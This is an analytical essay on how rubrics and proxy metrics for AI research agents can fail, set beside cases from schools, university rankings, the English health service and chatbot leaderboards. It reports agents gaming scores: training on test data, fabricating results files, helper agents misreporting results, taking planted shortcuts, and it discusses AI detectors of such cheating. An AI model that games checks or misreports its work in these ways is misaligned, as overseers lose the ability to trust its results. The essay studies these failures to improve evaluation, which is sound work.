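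A similar gap appeared in an older test of language models. In *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), models filled in missing functions in scientific analysis programs, and each program had to pass five tests. Gemini 3 Pro's code ran without an error 98.9% of the time but passed all five tests on only 36.6% of the problems, the highest share of any model. It passed none of the tests on 58% of the problems. Code that ran more reliably was not always correct more often. GPT-5.2 Pro's code ran without an error 96.6% of the time and o3's 85.2%, but o3 passed all five tests on more problems (31.7% against 28.0%).

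One of the problems was to calculate the volume of space that gravitational-wave detectors can survey. This requires adding up small contributions to the distance, and o4-mini used coarse steps that let a large error build up. GPT-4.1 used a method that adjusts its steps to keep the error small. Both methods are standard and run without crashing, so a check that the code runs would not have distinguished them.

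The same test scored answers to literature questions both by the share of correct reasoning steps and by the final answer. The best systems got about 65% of the steps right but gave the exact answer only about 10% to 20% of the time. These figures are compatible, because a model that independently gets each step right 65% of the time would get all the steps of a four-step question right only 18% of the time. A criterion that gives credit for each sound step can therefore give a respectable score to a system whose final answers are usually wrong.

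These models are a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher. But *PaperBenchX* tested much more recent agents and still found a large gap between running an experiment and getting the right result.

### Better agents and better reports

Process marks give some indication of correctness. In *PaperBenchX*, agents that scored well for execution usually scored well for validation too, and the ten agents' average scores for the two have a rank correlation of 0.85. In *Into the Unknown*, the nine agents' pass rates for integrity and for the other two conditions have a rank correlation of 0.92, although those two conditions also include process items such as supplying the required files.

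This is probably because a more capable model does most things better. It keeps better records and also gets more results right, even if the records don't make the results right. A composite score with many process criteria can therefore rank agents of very different ability in roughly the right order but still be a poor guide to whether a particular report is correct.

Training usually compares several attempts by one model at one task, so differences in capability between models do not affect the comparison. If the tidier attempts are no more likely to be correct, rewarding tidiness teaches the model to be tidier but not more correct. Averages for whole agents cannot show whether a model's tidier attempts at a task are more likely to be correct.

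Running time is an example of how such averages could mislead. In *Into the Unknown*, among agents working on the same problem, those that ran longer tended to pass fewer items, so an efficiency criterion based on time would have favoured the better agents. But the slowest agents were also among the weakest, and when Lee and colleagues compared papers by the same agent, running time had no clear relationship with pass rates. Cutting an agent's running time would therefore not be expected to improve its papers.

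### Honest work that did not answer the question

An agent can also keep good records, report its failures and still produce poor science. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with a "shadow evaluation". They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing time to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the two papers reviewed the results.

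One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. The reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents were competent engineers who ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faults in their computing environments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted. In the persona project, for example, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, but the lead agent caught the error each time.

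The agents' scientific judgement was much weaker. They relied on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and abandoned promising ideas after weak tests. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems while the agents were still working. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, without redesigning the research. This can raise an integrity mark, because a narrower claim is easier to support, but it brings the agent no closer to an answer. The agents also left more than half of their model-use budget unspent, which an efficiency criterion like the one in the running example would reward. Under that invented rubric, the papers would probably have earned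 high marks for integrity, detail and efficiency.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer was again lenient. It recommended accepting early drafts, while the other AI reviewers were much more critical. Both agents cited its favourable verdict in their final reports.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail in this way. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not simply report that they had no useful result. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6-sol and different agent software and saw most of the same failures.

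Cong Lu, who helped create an earlier research agent called the AI Scientist, argues that software with stricter constraints would easily have solved some of the agents' problems (Huxiu, *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究*, 2026, a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report). That seems plausible for failures such as going over the page limit or stopping early. It is less clear that stricter software would have helped an agent think of a better experiment.

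### Different definitions of honest and correct

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking by Claude Opus 4.8 in the shadow evaluation, but all 15 papers by the same model failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check in *Into the Unknown*. Both findings can be right because the first study looked for deception that makes an unsupported result seem convincing, while the second failed a paper if even one number or description did not match the records. The instructions also differed, since the lead agent in the shadow evaluation was told to double-check its helpers.

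The studies also use different standards for correctness. *PaperBenchX* counts a result as correct if it supports a claim in a published paper. In *Into the Unknown*, the scientist who proposed the study sets the standard, and in the shadow evaluation the original authors give their opinion. Zhang and colleagues check whether a paper matches its own files, which it can do even if its finding is false. None of these measures directly tests whether a new scientific claim is true. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the studies into a single estimate of how often good process goes with true findings.

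### Good results from bad process

Dropping the process criteria and scoring only the result could reward agents that cheat to get a good result. Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) study this problem in *Aligning Autoresearch* with a benchmark called HackBench. It contains the full logs of 169 runs in which agents worked on machine-learning research tasks and raised their score illegitimately, for example by training on the test data, reporting only favourable results or making up results files.

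In such tasks, a program calculates the score from the files the agent leaves at the end. If two runs leave the same files, they get the same score, even if one agent did the research and the other fabricated it. Raising the pass mark or giving the result more weight cannot separate them, so someone has to look at how the agent produced the files.

This also happens outside specially built tests. Li and colleagues report that the organisers of PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train language models, had to re-audit their ranking. Some agents had built training data around the test questions, and others had submitted a different model from the one they were supposed to train. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, some agents stopped training as soon as they reached the target. The evaluators needed the contest's human maintainer to distinguish such fragile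 gains from real improvements.

In *BAITBENCH*, Pradyumna Shyama Prasad and colleagues (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks that raised the score on a public test without breaking any stated rule. Agents took the shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, and instructions not to take them reduced this only slightly. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. The results may differ because agents find it easier to avoid obvious cheating than to recognise a misleading pattern in the data as a shortcut, but neither study tests this explanation.

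A better outcome test can catch some of these cases without process criteria. Suppose one agent's model scores 90% on the public test by using a shortcut but only 70% on new data, while another's scores 80% on both. The first model ranks higher on the public test, but the second would rank higher on a hidden test that used new data. Process criteria matter most when there is no such hidden test, as is normal in research on an unanswered question.

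Process checks also matter when the same result can have a good or a bad cause. In another experiment, Li and colleagues asked an agent to create benchmarks that other agents would find difficult. A low score from those agents could mean that the benchmark was challenging, or that it was broken or impossible, so an AI judge checked whether each version was valid, correct, feasible and useful. One version brought the score down to 47.4, the lowest so far in that run, but the judge rejected it as not feasible. The agent went back to an earlier version and later produced one that passed every check, on which the other agents scored 43.5. In this run, at least, the process check did not prevent a better result. However, the judge was the same model that had created the benchmarks, so it might have missed errors it was prone to make itself.

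Detecting bad process is difficult even for strong models. A typical HackBench log has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of the cheating. The best detector, Claude Opus 5, reached an average F1 score of 64.88 out of 100 for identifying the cheating commands. On average, it found 73% of the cheating commands in a run, and 70% of the commands it flagged were part of the cheating.

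A judge with this error rate would miss some cheating and sometimes flag the wrong step. The figures may not apply exactly to other research, because the researchers inserted the cheating into 128 of the 169 logs and it arose naturally in only 41. Every log in the benchmark contains cheating, so the benchmark can't measure how often a detector would wrongly flag an honest agent. That rate matters for any rubric that sets the whole score to zero when the judge finds an integrity violation.

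## Similar failures in schools, universities, health care and AI leaderboards

Employers also face this problem, because they can measure only some parts of a job and workers respond to what earns them money. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how an employer should set pay in that situation.

### Why a strong reward can backfire

One of their examples is a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can check whether the contractor finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail. The contractor will work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how they are split between speed and detail, because an hour of either takes the same effort. The finished job is worthless without attention to detail, however quickly the work goes.

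Suppose, with invented numbers, that the contractor works 8 hours a day for the fixed wage, and the value of a day's work is the hours spent on detail multiplied by the hours spent on speed. The homeowner asks for an even split and gets a value of 4 × 4 = 16. The homeowner then adds a bonus for speed. Only hours on speed now earn extra, so the contractor stops attending to detail. Even if the contractor works two more hours because of the bonus, the value falls to 0 × 10 = 0, although measured effort has risen from 4 hours to 10.

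In this model any bonus for speed has the same effect, so the best contract is a fixed wage, even though the homeowner can measure speed. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention.

The tasks don't always compete. Rewarding the measurable one can help both if work on it makes the other easier. Keeping a log may help a scientific agent in this way, because recording every setting makes its mistakes easier to trace. Polishing the report is more likely to take time and tokens away from checking the result.

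Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and another does the rest. A laboratory could likewise have one agent run the experiments and another write them up, and score only the second agent on detail.

A fixed wage has no exact equivalent in training. People on a fixed wage still do some good work because they enjoy it or take pride in it, whereas a model whose attempts all earn the same reward keeps whatever habits it had. Leaving a criterion out of the reward is therefore a good choice only if those habits are acceptable.

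When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, the main controversy was over paying teachers bonuses for test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and students' writing. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that measures used for pay may "aggregate highly disparate aspects of performance into a single number" and omit other essential aspects, as many composite scores do.

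### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which both *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise. Each can occur in rubric scoring:

- Regressional: the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so a top score is partly luck. The best-scoring of eight reports is often one that the judge overrated.
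- Extremal: strong optimisation pushes behaviour outside the range where the measure and the goal went together. Longer reports may be more thorough up to a point, but one of the models in *Rubric Dropout* ended up filling the maximum length with repeated headings.
- Causal: the measure and the goal go together without one causing the other. Careful agents keep full logs, but teaching an agent to keep full logs may not make it careful.
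- Adversarial: someone deliberately games the measure. An agent that expects the judge to look only at the final figure may write the expected numbers into its code.

*Embedded Agency* considers regressional failure the easiest to deal with, because an evaluator can discount high scores. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply once optimisation becomes strong enough. Adversarial failure requires a capable agent. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left it out because the models it tested were too weak to manipulate their reward on purpose. By 2026, some of the agents in Li and colleagues' logs were cheating without being told to.

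A measure with errors can still be worth pursuing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model in which the measure M is the goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

If the errors follow a normal distribution, they do little harm. For example, if G and ξ are independent and normal with equal variance, a report that scores 2 points above average on the measure is expected to be 1 point above average on the goal. Choosing the report with the highest score still tends to improve G, though by less than the score rises. The result reverses if huge errors are common enough, meaning that they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Among the very highest scores, a higher M then goes with a lower G. A judge that is often slightly wrong may therefore be safer than one that is nearly always right but that a rare trick can fool completely.

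### University rankings

U.S. News & World Report ranks American universities by a weighted set of proxies for quality, including small classes and well-qualified teachers. Columbia University climbed from 18th place in 1988 to joint second in the 2022 edition. *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (Thaddeus, 2022), by a mathematics professor at Columbia, compared the figures behind that rise with the university's own course listings, staff lists and reports to the government.

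| Indicator | Weight in the ranking | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | part of 8% for class size | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% |
| Classes with 50 or more students | part of 8% for class size | 8.9% | 10.6% to 12.4% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | at most 96% |
| Faculty who work full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |

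Every discrepancy favoured Columbia. The last one arose because Columbia told U.S. News that it had 173 part-time teachers outside medicine but told the government that it had 1,662. Columbia also claimed to have six students per teacher, but the summary of *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* puts the true number between eight and eleven.

In June 2022 Columbia announced that it would not submit data for the next U.S. News ranking. It said a thorough review of its processes would take too long to meet the deadline (Fortune, 2022). That September its provost admitted to "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class size and degrees, according to the local news site I Love the Upper West Side. Columbia then fell to 18th when U.S. News recalculated its position. The Daily Beast reported that U.S. News used federal data, its own survey of university leaders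 and, where data were missing, what it called "assigned competitive set values".

Columbia's second place rested on wrong figures and its 18th place a year later rested partly on values that U.S. News had assigned, so neither rank was a good guide for applicants, and the drop didn't reflect an equal decline in quality. Thaddeus told reporters that such a fall "discredits the whole ranking operation". Columbia later withdrew from the ranking, according to a TIME article that AALS, an association of American law schools, quotes. U.S. News can still rank a college that doesn't take part. TaxProf Blog (2022) notes that it still ranks Reed College, which has refused to submit data for nearly 30 years.

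The main failure was in the judging, because U.S. News did not adequately check the figures supplied by the universities it ranked. Different weights would not have corrected a false figure. Universities that reported honestly also lost ground. Princeton, Harvard, MIT and Yale all reported having some teachers without the highest degree in their field.

The share of teachers with the highest degree in their field is a weak criterion even when the data are right. Thaddeus found 69 teachers at Columbia College without such a degree, one of them a Nobel Prize winner. To get a perfect mark, a university would have to avoid hiring people like them.

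Like a university, a scientific agent reports on its own work, but an evaluator can check the agent's report far more easily by rerunning the code, as *PaperBenchX* does. An evaluator can't repeat a university's autumn term to check its figures, and Thaddeus had to compile the enrolments of more than 4,700 classes to estimate one indicator.

### Automated essay marking

Programs that mark essays have relied partly on features such as length, rare words and sentence structure, which are much easier to measure than the quality of an argument. These features correlate with good writing because good writers tend to have more to say and larger vocabularies. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the Babel Generator, which turns a few keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay full of rare words. Commercial marking programs gave its essays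 high marks.

This is mainly a causal failure, because adding length or rare words to an essay doesn't improve its argument. Changing the weights on length and vocabulary would not help much, because none of the criteria measures whether the essay makes sense.

The usual fix is to add a human judge. On the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, a person and a program both mark each essay, and a second person marks it if the two scores disagree. The Babel essays exposed a weakness in the programs, but they don't show how many real students gained marks by padding.

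A student sitting an exam submits one essay and learns the mark weeks later, whereas an agent in training may submit thousands of reports and have each one marked immediately. The agent can therefore learn that rare words raise its marks without anyone telling it. But its developers can test the judge before training starts by mixing a few meaningless reports in with the others and checking their marks.

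### Waiting-time targets in the English health service

From 2001 the British government published star ratings for health service organisations in England. Each rating combined about 50 measures into a single score. A few of these measures were key targets, many of them for waiting times. Managers of organisations with poor ratings risked public embarrassment and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006) examined the effects in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

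Reported waiting times fell sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department dropped from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004, although more people used these departments. By March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited over a year for a planned hospital admission. The share who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

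The ambulance figures suggest that the reward mattered a lot, because the target stayed the same. From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After this became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

Some of the reported improvement was not real. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, with a suspicious spike in arrivals at just under eight minutes. The share of emergency calls that services classed as life-threatening also ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours after they entered the building. To meet another target, for finding emergency patients a bed, one hospital put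 trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

The worst recorded harm came from a hospital that actually met its target for reducing the wait for new eye patients. It did so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor similarly moved all effort from detail to speed.

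The scheme's criteria left out follow-up care and most of the quality of treatment, and its judging relied heavily on data from the organisations themselves, with no systematic audit. Combining everything into one rating made these gaps harder to notice. A hospital with the top rating of three stars could have a dangerously bad department, and a study of adult critical care found no relationship between a hospital's stars and its clinical quality.

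Even so, the targets probably did shorten waits. In independent surveys, the share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in an emergency department rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05. Official figures rose by more than twice as much over roughly the same period, from 77% to about 95%. If the patients remembered correctly, the official figures overstated a real improvement. Auditors spot-checking 41 hospital organisations found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. This misreporting is serious, but probably too limited to explain the near disappearance of year-long waits across the country.

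An imperfect target can therefore do good when what it measures is valuable in itself and performance starts out poor. Long waits harmed patients, and hospitals had tolerated them for decades. A criterion for complete records might likewise improve agents that keep almost no records, even if it only encourages agents that already keep good ones to pad them.

Bevan and Hood don't claim to know how much of the improvement was genuine. Their companion article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, points out that when an organisation reports meeting its targets, neither the government nor the public can tell whether it is performing well overall, has neglected something else, or has manipulated its data.

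They would keep the targets but repair the system. They recommend independent audits of the data, inspectors who visit in person, and some uncertainty about what the inspectors will measure and when. They compare this uncertainty to speed cameras, where drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. At the time, however, the health service was moving towards more self-assessment and fewer visits.

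These repairs are much easier to make for scientific agents. An evaluator can keep a full log of every run, choose test cases at random and include hidden ones with known answers. The evaluator can also rerun an agent on the same task to see whether the result was luck, which a hospital can't do with a patient's treatment.

Training also makes one of the dangers worse. Bevan and Hood fear that honest managers will start gaming targets once they learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage to those who already do. That change takes time, and some people refuse to make it. Reinforcement learning has no built-in delay or resistance of this kind.

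### Chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into scores. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead to about 51%. The leaderboard uses how often voters prefer a model's answers as a proxy for the target, the model's general quality.

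Arena lets developers test unreleased models anonymously and see the results before deciding which to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private versions that Meta tested in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result, just as keeping the best of several marked attempts does. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the difference was within the margin of error, but a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that error.

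The size of the benefit is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two simulated gains that are hard to reconcile: about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimates the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. In March 2026 the top models from Anthropic, xAI and Google had 1,503, 1,495 and 1,494 points, according to Stanford HAI (2026), so even an 11-point gain would have temporarily lifted Google from third to first.

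Collecting new votes corrects for luck, but not for a model that pleases voters without being better. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes Arena's operators as saying Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Surge AI, a company with competing services, says this version answered "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis but no simple reply. Surge AI also disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it checked, though a competitor's count is not neutral evidence.

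Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, and that the result therefore doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard.

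Long answers can also win votes by looking thorough. One way to correct for this is to add length to the formula that predicts who wins:

log-odds that A beats B = skill of A − skill of B + β × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

The number β is estimated from the votes. If longer answers win more often than the models' skills would predict, β is positive and the advantage counts as an effect of length rather than skill. The correction can go too far, because some answers are longer for good reason. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for May 2026 describes the same kind of correction for two other biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company that had supplied the earlier part of the conversation.

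Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena took a milder step in September 2025, when it began labelling a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. Arena's April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several versions and receive the results privately. Arena has also launched a ranking that takes into account factual accuracy, which voters often can't judge for themselves.

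The judges were at fault when they preferred style to substance, but selective submission makes the published score too high even if every vote is fair and the formula is correct, because the developer chooses which score to publish. A scientific agent can do the same within a single project, perhaps in only hours, by trying 27 analyses and reporting the most impressive. Unlike Arena's readers, its evaluator can see the other 26 if the log is complete.

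Arena's newer leaderboard for agents had a flawed steerability score, which measured how often a model fixed a mistake immediately after a user pointed it out. An agent that made 2 mistakes in 100 turns and fixed 1 of them would score 50%. One that made 20 and fixed 16 would score 80%, even though it left 4 mistakes uncorrected rather than 1. The score for recovering from failed computer commands had a similar flaw, since it ignored sessions in which nothing went wrong.

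Arena changed both measures in autumn 2026 so that agents now get credit for being right the first time. It had kept records of the earlier sessions, so it could recalculate past scores under the new definitions.
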